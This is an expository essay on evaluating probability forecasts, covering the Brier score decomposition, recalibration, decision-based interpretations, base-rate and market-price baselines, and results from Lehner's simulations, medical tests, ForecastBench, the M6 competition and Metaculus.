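One objection is that full Bayes treated all its inputs as exact and might have scored better if it had allowed for uncertainty in them. Lehner called this "both correct and irrelevant". He argued that giving the procedure a correct description of the errors would recreate the condition without calibration error, while an estimated description would contain errors of its own.

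Lehner was excited by the results at first, because a simple count had beaten Bayes' rule on the measure that theorists use to justify the rule. After comparing the three measures, he concluded instead that "MSE is a poor error measure". Lehner and Sadigh left MSE out of their second study. They wrote that it had made Bayesian updating look "worse than useless" when the inputs were very uncertain, and called this misleading because squared error tends to penalize procedures whose reports are extreme. It is open to dispute whether the fault lies in the score or in the reports, and Lehner and Sadigh themselves advised people with doubtful inputs to update cautiously.

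## When a procedure scores worse than one half, what is at fault?

A procedure can score above 0.25 because its reports are uninformative, or because they are informative but too extreme. At an error range of 1.2, full Bayes scored 0.264 and the strong-evidence count 0.239, and Lehner decided that squared error was a poor measure. Judging whether he was right requires separating how well a procedure sorts the questions from how confident its reports are.

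### Murphy's three parts

Allan Murphy published the usual way of doing this in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). It starts by grouping the questions according to the report they received. Let group k contain a share w of the questions, with report r and frequency of yes f. The average cost within the group is f(1 − f) + (r − f)², by the same algebra as for the expected score. Averaging over the groups gives

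Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

where

- calibration error = Σ w(r − f)²
- resolution = Σ w(f − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b), with b the base rate

Murphy's own name for the calibration error is "reliability", although a high value is bad. Merkle and Hartman suggest "miscalibration" instead.

Here is a forecaster who has answered 200 questions, half of which turned out to be yes:

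| Report | Questions | Turned out yes | Frequency | Contribution to calibration error | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.01875 | 0.0120 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.01875 | 0.0120 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.0385 | 0.0250 |

The score is 0.0385 − 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.2635, which is worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering one half. Yet the forecaster knows something, because the claims marked 0.95 were true more than twice as often as those marked 0.05. The score is above 0.25 only because the calibration error exceeds the resolution, and nearly all of that error comes from the extreme reports.

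Recalibration replaces each report with the frequency in its row, so 0.95 becomes 0.70 and 0.05 becomes 0.30. The score falls to 0.225. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that calibration error is exactly how much recalibration lowers the score (0.2635 − 0.225), and resolution is how much the recalibrated reports improve on the base-rate answer (0.25 − 0.225). Bröcker (2008) proves in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that every proper score splits this way, and that a better-informed forecaster has more resolution.

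Recalibration can't add information. If the reports are uninformative, the frequency is the same in every group, apart from chance, and recalibration turns them all into the base rate.

### What recalibration needs

The forecaster in the table got the corrected numbers from the same 200 answers used to rescore them, which makes the recalibrated score look better than it should. An uninformative reporter who uses ten different numbers on 100 balanced questions will have an apparent resolution of about 0.0225 by chance alone, almost as much as the real resolution in the table. If every report is a different number, each group contains a single question, so the "frequency" is that question's outcome and the recalibrated score is a meaningless 0.

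A fair test uses past outcomes to correct new reports. If the forecaster has m past answers at each of the four levels, errors in the estimated frequencies add 0.225/m to the expected score. With ten past answers per level, the recalibrated reports would score 0.2475, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering one half. With a hundred per level, they would score 0.227.

Rounding the reports into a few groups puts more answers in each group, but the three parts then add up to the score of the rounded reports, not the original ones. Siegert recommends calculating the parts as differences between scores, which avoids this problem, and mentions smoother corrections such as logistic regression, which fits a curve instead of a separate frequency for each group. Merkle and Hartman also point out that when questions cover mixed topics, the choice of which answer counts as "yes" is often arbitrary,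 and changing the labels changes the base rate and the values of the parts.

The correction also has to be learned from cases like the ones it will be used on. In Lehner and Sadigh's simulation, reports above 0.89 from full Bayes were 7.1 times as common for true hypotheses as for false ones when the inputs were exact, but only 1.9 times as common at an error range of 1.2. With equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, such a report should become 0.88 when the inputs are exact and 0.66 at the larger error range. A correction learned from exact inputs would leave most of the overconfidence in place when the inputs were inaccurate.

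### Recalibrating Lehner's procedures

Lehner did not publish the individual reports from his simulation, but his d′ values allow a rough estimate of what recalibration would have done. Suppose that half the hypotheses are true, and that the reports vary equally around their average for true and for false hypotheses. The correlation between reports and outcomes is then

correlation = d′/√(d′² + 4)

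and the best straight-line recalibration has a score of

0.25 × (1 − correlation²) = 1/(4 + d′²)

At an error range of 1.2, this gives:

| Procedure | d′ | Correlation | Score as reported | Estimated score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayes | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.264 | 0.22 |
| Strong-evidence count | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.239 | 0.24 |

Both estimates are below 0.25, and full Bayes is now ahead. The count hardly changes because its reports were already cautious.

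The estimate is too rough to rank the two procedures by itself. Without input error, full Bayes is already calibrated and scores 0.088, but the formula gives 0.107. That discrepancy is larger than the gap between the two procedures in the table. Lehner seems to have calculated d′ with a shortcut that assumes bell-shaped distributions, but the distribution of full Bayes's reports is U-shaped.

A calculation that doesn't use d′ gives a similar answer. Imagine moving every report from full Bayes halfway to one half. This divides the variance of the reports by four and their covariance with the outcomes by two. Since the reports average one half, the original score is 0.25 plus the variance minus twice the covariance, and the new score works out as

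0.257 − variance/4

The variance was 0.162 with exact inputs and 0.137 with purely random ones. If it was between these values at a range of 1.2, the new score is about 0.22. Moving the reports a tenth of the way to one half would have been enough to give full Bayes the same score as always answering one half.

Lehner and Sadigh's later tables allow a more direct check, because they show how often the reports fell into each of nine ranges. The scores below are for four pieces of evidence at an error range of 1.2. They give true and false hypotheses equal weight and treat each Bayesian report as the middle of its range:

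| Procedure | d′ | Score as reported | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.236 |
| Count that allows for interactions | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.238 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.245 |
| Simple count | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.245 |

The d′ values are smaller than in 1990, but full Bayes again has a higher value than the simple count. Before recalibration, the counts scored better than the Bayesian procedures. After recalibration, the two procedures that allow for interactions among the pieces of evidence score almost the same, as do the two that ignore interactions. The way a procedure combined the evidence mainly affected its confidence, while its use of interactions determined how much information it could extract.

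Lehner's complaint is therefore justified if the aim is to find which procedure extracts the most information from the evidence, because the raw score ranked the procedures wrongly on that. But the overconfidence was real, and anyone who had to use the reports uncorrected would have been worse off with full Bayes.

### Allowing for errors in the inputs

Without past outcomes, a reporter can still correct for overconfidence by estimating how inaccurate the inputs are. Lehner thought this irrelevant, since a correct description of the errors would restore the condition without calibration error, but that argument confuses calibration with information. At an error range of 2.0, the inputs are pure noise. A Bayesian who knew this would report one half every time and score 0.25, whereas full Bayes scored 0.088 with exact inputs. With less error, the score would lie between the two. A Bayesian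 with a correct description of the errors could never have an expected score above 0.25, so the result that Lehner found striking could not occur.

Lehner was right that an estimated description would contain errors of its own, but it can be quite wrong and still help. Take a person whose only input is the initial probability, with an actual error range of 1.2. Reporting it unchanged gives an expected score of 0.262. The person can instead move the input towards one half, by the amount that would be best for whatever error range they believe in:

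| Believed error range | Share of the distance from one half that remains | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.262 |
| 0.8 | 76% | 0.246 |
| 1.2 (correct) | 41% | 0.238 |
| 1.6 | 11% | 0.244 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0.250 |

Someone who believes the range is 0.8 or 1.6 makes a considerable mistake but still scores better than one half. The believed range is a single number, which is much easier to get roughly right than 31 separate probabilities. This correction would not help if the errors were all in the same direction, as when an expert overestimates every disease risk, but Lehner's errors were random.

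### The cost of acting on the reports

Squared error also has a meaning in terms of decisions, which counts against Lehner's verdict. For example, suppose a farmer can cover a crop against frost. Covering it needlessly costs t, and leaving it uncovered in a frost costs 1 − t. If the probability of frost is p, covering costs (1 − p)t on average and not covering costs p(1 − t). These are equal when p = t, so the farmer should cover the crop if p is above t. The threshold t is low when covering the crop needlessly costs little compared with the frost damage.

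Now let the farmer treat a report r as the true probability. If there is frost, the farmer suffers a loss of 1 − t whenever t is above r. If there is none, the loss is t whenever t is below r. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average losses are

frost: ∫ᵣ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − r)²/2

no frost: ∫₀ʳ t dt = r²/2

If people act on the reports at face value and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average loss is half the mean squared error, so the Brier score is twice that loss. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to work by Shuford and others in 1966 and credits this interpretation to Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). It states the result without the factor of two, although its table of costs implies that factor.

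Under this interpretation, the constant one-half answer means taking every precaution with a threshold below one half and none with a threshold above it, which gives an average loss of 0.125. People who took the reports of full Bayes at face value at an error range of 1.2 would have had an average loss of 0.132. They would have done better to ignore the evidence, so full Bayes's worse score was correct.

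Lehner and Sadigh objected that squared error tends to penalize extreme reports, but other proper scores do so too. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no proper score can give all unskilled forecasts the same score. For an event with a 30 percent chance, a strictly proper score must rank a constant answer of 0.3 above a constant answer of 0.9, though neither takes any skill once the base rate is known. The logarithmic score would have penalized full Bayes even more than squared error did. In the 1991 distributions, full Bayes is about 27 percent worse than one half by the logarithmic score (0.88 against 0.69) and about 16 percent worse by squared error.

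### Rankings at a single threshold

An average over all thresholds may not describe any particular decision. The 1991 distributions show how much the comparison between full Bayes and one half depends on the threshold. These are the average losses at an error range of 1.2, with equal numbers of true and false hypotheses:

| Threshold | Full Bayes at face value | Full Bayes recalibrated | Always one half |
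|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.106 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 0.22 | 0.156 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 0.33 | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.195 | 0.220 |
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.250 |

The losses for thresholds above one half mirror these. Full Bayes is useful even without correction when the two mistakes are about equally bad, but it does harm when one is much worse than the other and the threshold is therefore far from one half. At a threshold of 0.11, for example, people should take the precaution unless they have strong evidence against the hypothesis, and the very low reports from full Bayes too often look like such evidence. Recalibration raises those reports to about 0.34, so people at that threshold always take the precaution and lose no more than they would if they were given the constant one-half answer.

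In medicine the relevant thresholds are often very low. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, imagine a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to cure, such as an aggressive infection that responds to antibiotics. One patient in five has it. A sensitive test detects 95 percent of cases but is also positive for half of the healthy patients. A specific test detects half of the cases and is positive for 5 percent of the healthy patients.

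Assel and colleagues compare the tests by *net benefit*. This is the share of patients who rightly receive treatment, minus the share who receive it needlessly multiplied by t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 5 percent, one missed case is as bad as 19 unnecessary treatments:

| Strategy | Brier score at face value | Brier score recalibrated | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
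| Sensitive test | 0.410 | 0.139 | 0.169 | 0.090 |
| Specific test | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0 | 0 |

If a positive result is read as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0, the sensitive test scores much worse than 0.25. But for a doctor who treats at any probability above 5 percent, following the test is the best of the four strategies. It beats treating everyone, which is what that doctor would do if every report were one half.

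Overconfidence explains most of the 0.41 score but not the ranking of the two tests, since the specific test still scores better after recalibration. The ranking depends on the thresholds. If doctors treat exactly the patients who test positive, the sensitive test is better at every threshold below 20 percent and the specific test is better at every threshold above it. Spreading the thresholds evenly therefore puts four fifths of them above 20 percent, where the specific test is better, although no sensible doctor would use those thresholds for this disease.

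Assel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use net benefit instead of the Brier score to judge clinical value. Flores and colleagues prefer to keep squared error but average only over plausible thresholds. Before scoring, they raise every report below the plausible range to the range's lower end and reduce every report above it to the upper end. If doctors disagree only about thresholds between 2 and 3 percent, reported risks of 4 percent and 40 percent lead to the same treatment, so they should receive the same penalty. Within the range, the score still rewards accurate probabilities.

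Flores and colleagues tried scoring over a plausible range of thresholds on models that predict breast cancer, for which guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a risk between 1.66 and 3 percent. A machine-learning model tuned to a threshold of 2 percent had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the other three models, but the best score over the plausible range, 0.000545 compared with 0.000662. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) also adapts the score to clinical use, by giving thresholds different weights. Flores and colleagues think doctors will find it easier to name a lowest and a highest plausible threshold than to specify a whole distribution.

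These are good reasons not to choose a medical test by its ordinary Brier score. They don't help Lehner much, because his simulation wasn't about a particular decision. His thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65 were illustrative, and with them, at the same error range, the strong-evidence count's rate of wrong decisions was less than one percentage point lower than full Bayes's.

### Why noise seemed harmless in the medical networks

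Henrion and colleagues added severe noise to their medical networks, but it did little harm. They added random errors to the log-odds, using ten noisy versions of each network for each kind and amount of noise. Even at the lowest noise setting, the odds were typically wrong by a factor of around ten, so an input of 0.8 could easily become 0.29 or 0.98.

Henrion and colleagues argued that such noise matters little because only the average of a noisy probability should count. In their example, a system that always reports 0.7 and one that switches between 1 and 0.4 both score 0.58 on their measure (the paper gives 0.56, an addition error). The second system is badly calibrated in the usual sense, since 70 percent of the patients have the disease whether it reports 1 or 0.4, but they call it well calibrated because its reports average 0.7.

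The second system's squared error is higher by 0.09, and this difference reflects bad decisions. Doctors with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 should treat all these patients, but the second system leads them to leave half untreated. Doctors with thresholds between 0.7 and 1 should treat none, but it leads them to treat half. Each group adds 0.0225 to the average loss, for a total of 0.045, half the difference in squared error. Henrion and colleagues expected decisions to be at least as robust as diagnoses, but in their own example the noise makes decisions worse without changing their measure of diagnosis.

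Their reassurance about strong evidence does hold under squared error. Each error is between 0 and 1, so squaring it never makes it larger, and the Brier score can't exceed 1 minus the average probability given to the truth. With all the test results available, that average was 0.978 before they added noise, so the Brier score was at most 0.022. A noisy network would also certainly beat one half as long as its average stayed above 0.75.

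With only the patients' first symptoms, the network for three diseases gave the truth an average probability of just 0.22, even without noise. Reports with that average must have a Brier score of at least 0.78², or 0.61. The likely cause is that Henrion and colleagues deliberately made disease much more common in the test cases than the network's initial probabilities implied, so that there would be more diseases to diagnose. Recalibrating the network on those cases would improve its test score but make it overestimate how many patients were ill in an ordinary clinic.

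## When is one half too easy a baseline?

Suppose that one event in ten comes true and a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.15. That is much better than the 0.25 from always answering one half, but worse than the 0.09 that someone would get by answering 10 percent every time without reading the questions.

The gap between the two baselines is 0.16 here, but only 0.04 if 30 percent of the answers are yes and 0.01 if 40 percent are. One half is therefore a demanding baseline only when yes and no are about equally common. Mason (2008), in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, says that whether 0.1 is a good score for a month of rain forecasts depends on how often it rains. It is a good score if it rains on half the days, but if it rains on one day in ten, always reporting 10 percent does better.

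Mason also discusses a famous set of tornado forecasts by J. P. Finley, an American forecaster of the 1880s, and rounds the numbers for simplicity. In about 2,800 forecasts, Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 30 times. There were 50 tornadoes in all, so 20 came without warning. If we read his forecasts as reports of 1 and 0, they compare with simpler procedures as follows:

| Procedure | Brier score |
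|---|---|
| Always one half | 0.2500 |
| 100 tornado forecasts placed at random | 0.0523 |
| Finley's forecasts | 0.0321 |
| Always "no tornado" | 0.0179 |
| Always the base rate (1.8%) | 0.0175 |
| Finley's forecasts, recalibrated | 0.0146 |

The mean squared error of Finley's tornado forecasts is about an eighth of that from always answering one half, but he would have scored better by never forecasting a tornado. He still had some ability to predict them, since a tornado followed 30 percent of his warnings and less than 1 percent of his other forecasts. Mason puts the probability of getting 30 or more warnings right by chance at about 1 in 10³².

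### Rewording the questions

Suppose we ask 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by June?" and the answer to ten of them is yes. If we reword them all as "Will this fail to happen by June?", the base rate rises from 10 to 90 percent. A report of 0.2 becomes 0.8 and every outcome flips, so each report is as far from its outcome as before and nobody's score changes.

Now suppose we toss a coin for each question to decide whether to change it from "Will this happen?" to "Will this fail to happen?" About half of the answers will then be yes, so the base-rate answer is about one half and scores about 0.25, the same as the constant one-half answer. The events are no harder to predict, however. The rewording raises the error only for a procedure that ignores the wording, and anyone who reads the questions can still score 0.09 by answering 10 percent to the first form and 90 percent to the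 second.

Merkle and Hartman shuffle the answers in this way to analyse tournaments with mixed topics, and call the resulting base rate "artificial". They also mention the alternative of recording whether the status quo continued or ended. This makes the base rate meaningful again, but it doesn't work for every question, because some have no obvious status quo, for example which range a stock index will end up in.

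Rewording the questions can also expose a forecaster who favors one answer. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tested PaLM 2, an early Google language model, on events from a prediction market where Google employees trade play money. The model gave the events an average probability of 25 percent. When asked about the opposite of each event, it gave answers that implied an average of 40 percent for the original events, and its Brier score worsened from 0.122 to 0.181. The model tended to give low probabilities to whatever it was asked about, which helped its score on the original questions because most of those events did not happen.

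### Negative skill

The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the baseline's, and it shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The forecaster who scored 0.15 has a skill of 0.40 against one half and −0.67 against the base rate. Finley's skill is 0.87 against one half, 0.39 against random tornado forecasts and −0.83 against the base rate.

A forecaster with negative skill may therefore still know something. Jolliffe and Stephenson recount that Mason objected to this in 2004 and proposed a baseline that depends on the forecasts themselves, so that uninformed forecasts would not have a negative expected skill score. They point out that a positive skill score would then no longer imply skill. They suggest requiring forecasters to beat the best possible uninformed answer, or dropping the word "skill" and just comparing scores. By 2008 Mason thought it appropriate for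 uninformed procedures to get different scores, because the base-rate answer is calibrated and the others are not.

The base rate is often known only after the questions are answered. With a new kind of question, people may not know in advance whether 10 or 40 percent of the answers will be yes. If the base rate is 10 percent, someone who guesses 30 percent scores 0.13 on average, while someone who knew the base rate would score 0.09. Where there are past questions of the same kind, a fairer baseline is the fraction of them that were answered yes. With 20 past questions and a 10 percent chance of yes on every question, this baseline's expected score is 0.0945.

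Calculating the base rate from the questions being scored also makes the skill score improper, as Jolliffe and Stephenson note, though the effect disappears in large samples. The reason is that the same squared error lowers the skill more when few events happen, because the baseline is then smaller. Forecasters should thus prepare a little more for that case. If 20 independent claims each have a 10 percent chance, the best single report for all of them is about 9 percent. (This leaves out the one case in eight where none comes true and the skill score is undefined.)

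### Mixing different kinds of question

Even the base rate can be too easy a baseline. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can do no better than report how often an event usually happens on each island. Suppose the temperature passes some threshold on 90 percent of days on one island and 10 percent on the other. Reporting the local frequency scores 0.09 on both. But if a researcher pools the two islands, the base rate is one half, the baseline scores 0.25, and the forecasters appear to have a skill of 0.64. In Hamill and Juras's simulation, this apparent skill grew as the two climates became more different.

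The forecasters know which island they are on, but so does everyone who lives there. The same problem affected scores for real rainfall forecasts in the United States. Hamill and Juras graded 25 winters of these forecasts with a score for yes-or-no forecasts on which random forecasts should get 0 and perfect ones 1. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all places, but only about 0.28 when they averaged over six groups of places with similar rainfall frequencies.

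When base rates differ between groups, one remedy is to calculate skill separately for each group, if there is enough data. Another is to change the question, for instance by asking whether the temperature will exceed the local median. The base rate is then one half everywhere, so always answering one half is the right baseline.

Forecasting tournaments mix questions in the same way. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set with 50 questions that are like coin flips and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5 percent. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips. Another is good at the coin flips but just answers 5 percent to every question about a rare event:

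| Procedure | Coin flips | Rare events | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overall base rate (27.5%) | 0.301 | 0.098 | 0.199 |
| Base rate of each group | 0.25 | 0.0475 | 0.149 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Good at coin flips | 0.15 | 0.0475 | 0.099 |

The forecaster who is clueless about rare events wins because there was only 0.0475 to gain on those questions. Telling 40 percent chances from 60 percent ones improves the score on a balanced set by 0.01, which is much less than 0.0475. The example therefore doesn't support Paleka and colleagues' conclusion that no skill at predicting very rare events can make up for being unable to tell 40 percent chances from 60 percent ones. The winner in their example has far more skill than that, since a calibrated forecaster must be right about 82 percent of the time to score 0.15 on the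 coin flips. One who was right less than about 72 percent of the time would lose to the expert on rare events.

Averaging the skill scores of the two groups reverses the ranking. The expert on rare events has skills of 0 and 1, averaging 0.5, while the other forecaster has 0.4 and 0, averaging 0.2. But this average can penalize small errors heavily. A forecaster who says 10 percent about events with a 1 percent chance adds only 0.008 to the Brier score, yet has a skill of −0.82 on that group. Neither average is right for every purpose. If the rare events are earthquakes, predicting them perfectly is far more valuable than the resulting improvement in the Brier score would imply.

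### Scores built around the base rate

One can change the score instead of the baseline. Robert Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) starts from the symmetry of the usual scores. A calibrated forecaster expects the worst Brier score when the honest report is one half, even if such events usually happen only 10 percent of the time and a report of one half therefore shows some knowledge. Winkler proposed asymmetric scores, under which a calibrated forecaster expects the worst score when the honest report equals the base rate.

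In the version based on squared error, higher is better:

asymmetric score = (squared error of the base rate − squared error of the report)/D

Here D is the squared distance from the base rate to the end of the scale on the report's side of it. With a base rate b, it is (1 − b)² for reports above b and b² for reports below it. Reporting the base rate always earns 0, and a correct report of 0 or 1 earns 1. For a calibrated forecaster and a base rate of 0.1, the expected scores are:

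| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Asymmetric score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The asymmetric score is still proper, and Winkler applied it to a large set of precipitation forecasts. But it requires an agreed base rate for every question, and its rewards can look odd. Correctly lowering the probability from 10 to 5 percent earns more than correctly raising it from 10 to 50 percent, even though the first change reduces the expected squared error by only 0.0025, compared with 0.16 for the second.

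Pratt and colleagues tried something simpler. They calculated the Brier score separately for events that happened and events that did not, and then averaged the two. Their scores imply that about a quarter of the events happened, so the table also shows the result of always saying 25 percent:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Events that happened | Events that did not | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
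| Employees' market | 0.133 | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.175 |
| PaLM 2, simple prompt | 0.122 | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.196 |
| PaLM 2, told to consider base rates | 0.156 | 0.455 | 0.053 | 0.254 |
| Always 25% | 0.191 | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
| Always one half | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The model did better than the employees on the ordinary score but worse on the weighted one. Under the weighted score, one half is again the best constant answer, whatever the base rate. The model that considered base rates did slightly worse than a constant one half.

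But the weighted score isn't proper. In a large set where 10 percent of events happen, each yes counts nine times as much as each no, so a forecaster who thinks an event has a 30 percent chance gets the best expected score by reporting about 79 percent. The score rewards exaggerating the chances of uncommon events, and the employees' market did exaggerate them, with an average probability of 33 percent. The market's win is therefore weak evidence that the employees knew more than the model. The reworded questions are better evidence that the model's ordinary score made it look better than it was.

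### Copying the market price

Copying somebody else's forecast is the hardest simple baseline to beat. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability that anyone can copy without knowing the subject. Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that ambitious benchmarks measure a forecaster's advantage over the crowd and even show AI systems past prices.

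ForecastBench takes half of its questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and it shows forecasters the price for each of these. In *The Copier Line* (August 2026), the pseudonymous forum writer Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench forecasters with the market. Nearly all were AI systems, but one entry was the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. For each entry, Dominus subtracted the market's squared error from the forecaster's on every question, then redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the average difference varied.

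Dominus corrected for the number of entries, aiming to keep false findings to 5 percent of all findings. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was better. Without it, two entries were better than the market, an AI system called Cassi by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017.

Dominus writes that no forecaster demonstrably beat the price it was shown, but forecasters saw the price from ten days before their forecasts were due, while the test used the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767, so a forecaster who always copied the older price would have scored 0.0076 worse on average than the newer one. Some of the 442 may therefore have been as good as the price they saw, and the two leaders' margins over that price were probably larger than reported.

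The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, told Dominus that the newer price was appropriate because these AI systems have tools. A system that can look up the current price can also copy it. But that argument does not apply to entries that had only the older price.

When applying the correction, Dominus chose to test for winners and losers separately. Testing for both at once would almost certainly have let the two leaders pass, because the hundreds of clear losers would have made the threshold much less strict. But passing would not have proved much, since a 5 percent rate allows about 22 false findings among some 440, and both leaders could be among them.

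Dominus considers it fair to judge the two leaders without a correction, because others had already singled them out. That reason is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, than for Cassi. The institute had named Cassi because it ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, so much of the data used to test Cassi had probably already helped to select it. The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions, which they answered on a single day in July 2024. Redrawing questions one at a time treats them as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

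The market price is a much harder baseline to beat than one half. On the Brier Index, where one half gets 50, Dominus estimates that copying the older price would get 70.9. The benchmark's own AI models had a median of 51.5 when they didn't see the price and 68.1 when they did, so those that saw it would typically have scored higher by copying it. Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, so those prices already implied a nearly certain answer.

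## Have human forecasters beaten one half?

Market prices already reflect most of what the public knows, so forecasting which investments will do best is very hard. In the M6 competition, teams made forecasts every four weeks, twelve times between March 2022 and early 2023, for 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares but usually hold many assets. Each time, they gave each asset a probability of finishing in each fifth of the return ranking. The score to beat was 0.16, the ranked probability score for giving every fifth the same probability.

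In *The M6 forecasting competition*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) report that 38 of the 163 teams that entered at the start beat 0.16, the score for equal probabilities, over the whole competition. Another 25 submitted equal probabilities, and the other 100 did worse. The median score was 0.162 and the mean 0.179. The best team scored 0.1565, only 2.2 percent better than equal probabilities.

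The 38 successes are weak evidence of skill, because a team that changed the equal probabilities slightly and at random would have had nearly an even chance of beating them. But three teams beat the equal probabilities in all twelve periods. By luck alone, only about one team in 4,000 would do that, so those three probably had some skill.

Knowledge of past results was enough for Vilar to come eighth, with 0.1573. Stocks move more than funds, so they finish more often in the top or bottom fifth. He combined this pattern with each asset's own past results and kept his probabilities close to the averages. This method predicts which assets will move a lot but gives little indication of the direction, so, as he points out, it is of little use to an investor. Makridakis and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between the teams' forecasting scores and their investment results.

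Bold forecasts scored badly. A forecaster who was certain that every asset would finish in the middle fifth would have scored 0.24, and one who was certain of the top fifth would have scored 0.40. Even the 38 successful teams were overconfident, as results they gave a probability above 30 percent happened less often than they said. Many teams also made little effort, with 39 submitting only one set of forecasts, which the organisers reused in every period. All five winners of forecasting prizes submitted new forecasts each period.

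When the organisers averaged the forecasts of all 138 teams that had departed from equal probabilities, the result beat 0.16. This can happen even if most of the individual forecasts are worse than 0.16, because for any group of people answering the same question

average squared error = squared error of the average report + variance of the reports

For example, if two people report 0.9 and 0.5 for something that happens, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. Their average report of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, and the remaining 0.04 is the variance of the two reports. The ranked probability score is an average of squared errors, so it follows the same rule. The difference between the mean score of 0.179 and a combined score below 0.16 is therefore due to disagreement among the teams.

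### Metaculus questions about AI

Critics have described the record of the Metaculus crowd on AI questions as close to chance. The platform publishes two combined forecasts for each question. One is the median of its users' reports, with more weight on recent ones. The other gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result towards 0 or 1, to correct for excessive caution. These are their Brier scores for yes-or-no questions in the platform's artificial intelligence category, at different times before the answer was known:

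| Time before the answer | Questions | Crowd median | Weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

A year ahead, the crowd median did slightly worse than always answering one half, but 13 questions are far too few to show that it is a worse forecaster. The last row is a single question on which the crowd was very slightly on the wrong side of one half. The rows also cover different questions, because only long-running ones have a forecast from a year before the answer. A better test of early forecasts uses the forecast a tenth of the way through each question's lifetime. At that point, the crowd median scored 0.226 on 64 questions from all the platform's AI categories.

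Metaculus replied to the critics with its own analysis of 64 AI questions, which had 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The crowd median scored 0.207 and the weighted forecast 0.182. The critics' figure of 0.237 came from a smaller selection of questions. Over the whole life of the questions, the platform's track record gives a similar 0.210 for the crowd median but a better 0.160 for the weighted forecast. A tenth of the way through, it gives 0.182 for the weighted forecast, which may explain the discrepancy.

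One half is a reasonable baseline for these questions. Answering each one with the share of earlier questions in its category that resolved yes would have scored 0.248. The crowd's advantage of 0.043 is probably real, but it is slightly less than two standard errors if the crowd was calibrated and the 64 questions were independent. Metaculus was therefore too confident in calling chance an untenable explanation for the score.

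The platform's staff also simulated what would happen if every claim came true with exactly the probability the crowd had given it. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the crowd scored worse than 0.207 despite being perfectly calibrated. The staff suspect that AI questions are harder than most. The simulation can't prove this, because it was run on the assumption that the crowd's uncertainty was correct, and the weighted forecast scored better using the same users' predictions.

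The crowd did better on 88 questions with a numerical answer, such as the date when a company would announce the first general AI system. Metaculus graded these by averaging the Brier score over all claims of the form "the answer is below x". The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for an even spread of probability over each question's allowed range. But an even spread is easy to beat if much of the range is implausible.

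### Two public contests

The Metaculus scores are for combined forecasts. Individual forecasts come from a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions about 2022, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine. They could spend at most five minutes on each question. The blog Astral Codex Ten (2023) reports that someone who answered 50 percent throughout would have placed at the 11th percentile, so about nine in ten entrants did better. This ranking used only the 61 questions that also had prediction-market prices.

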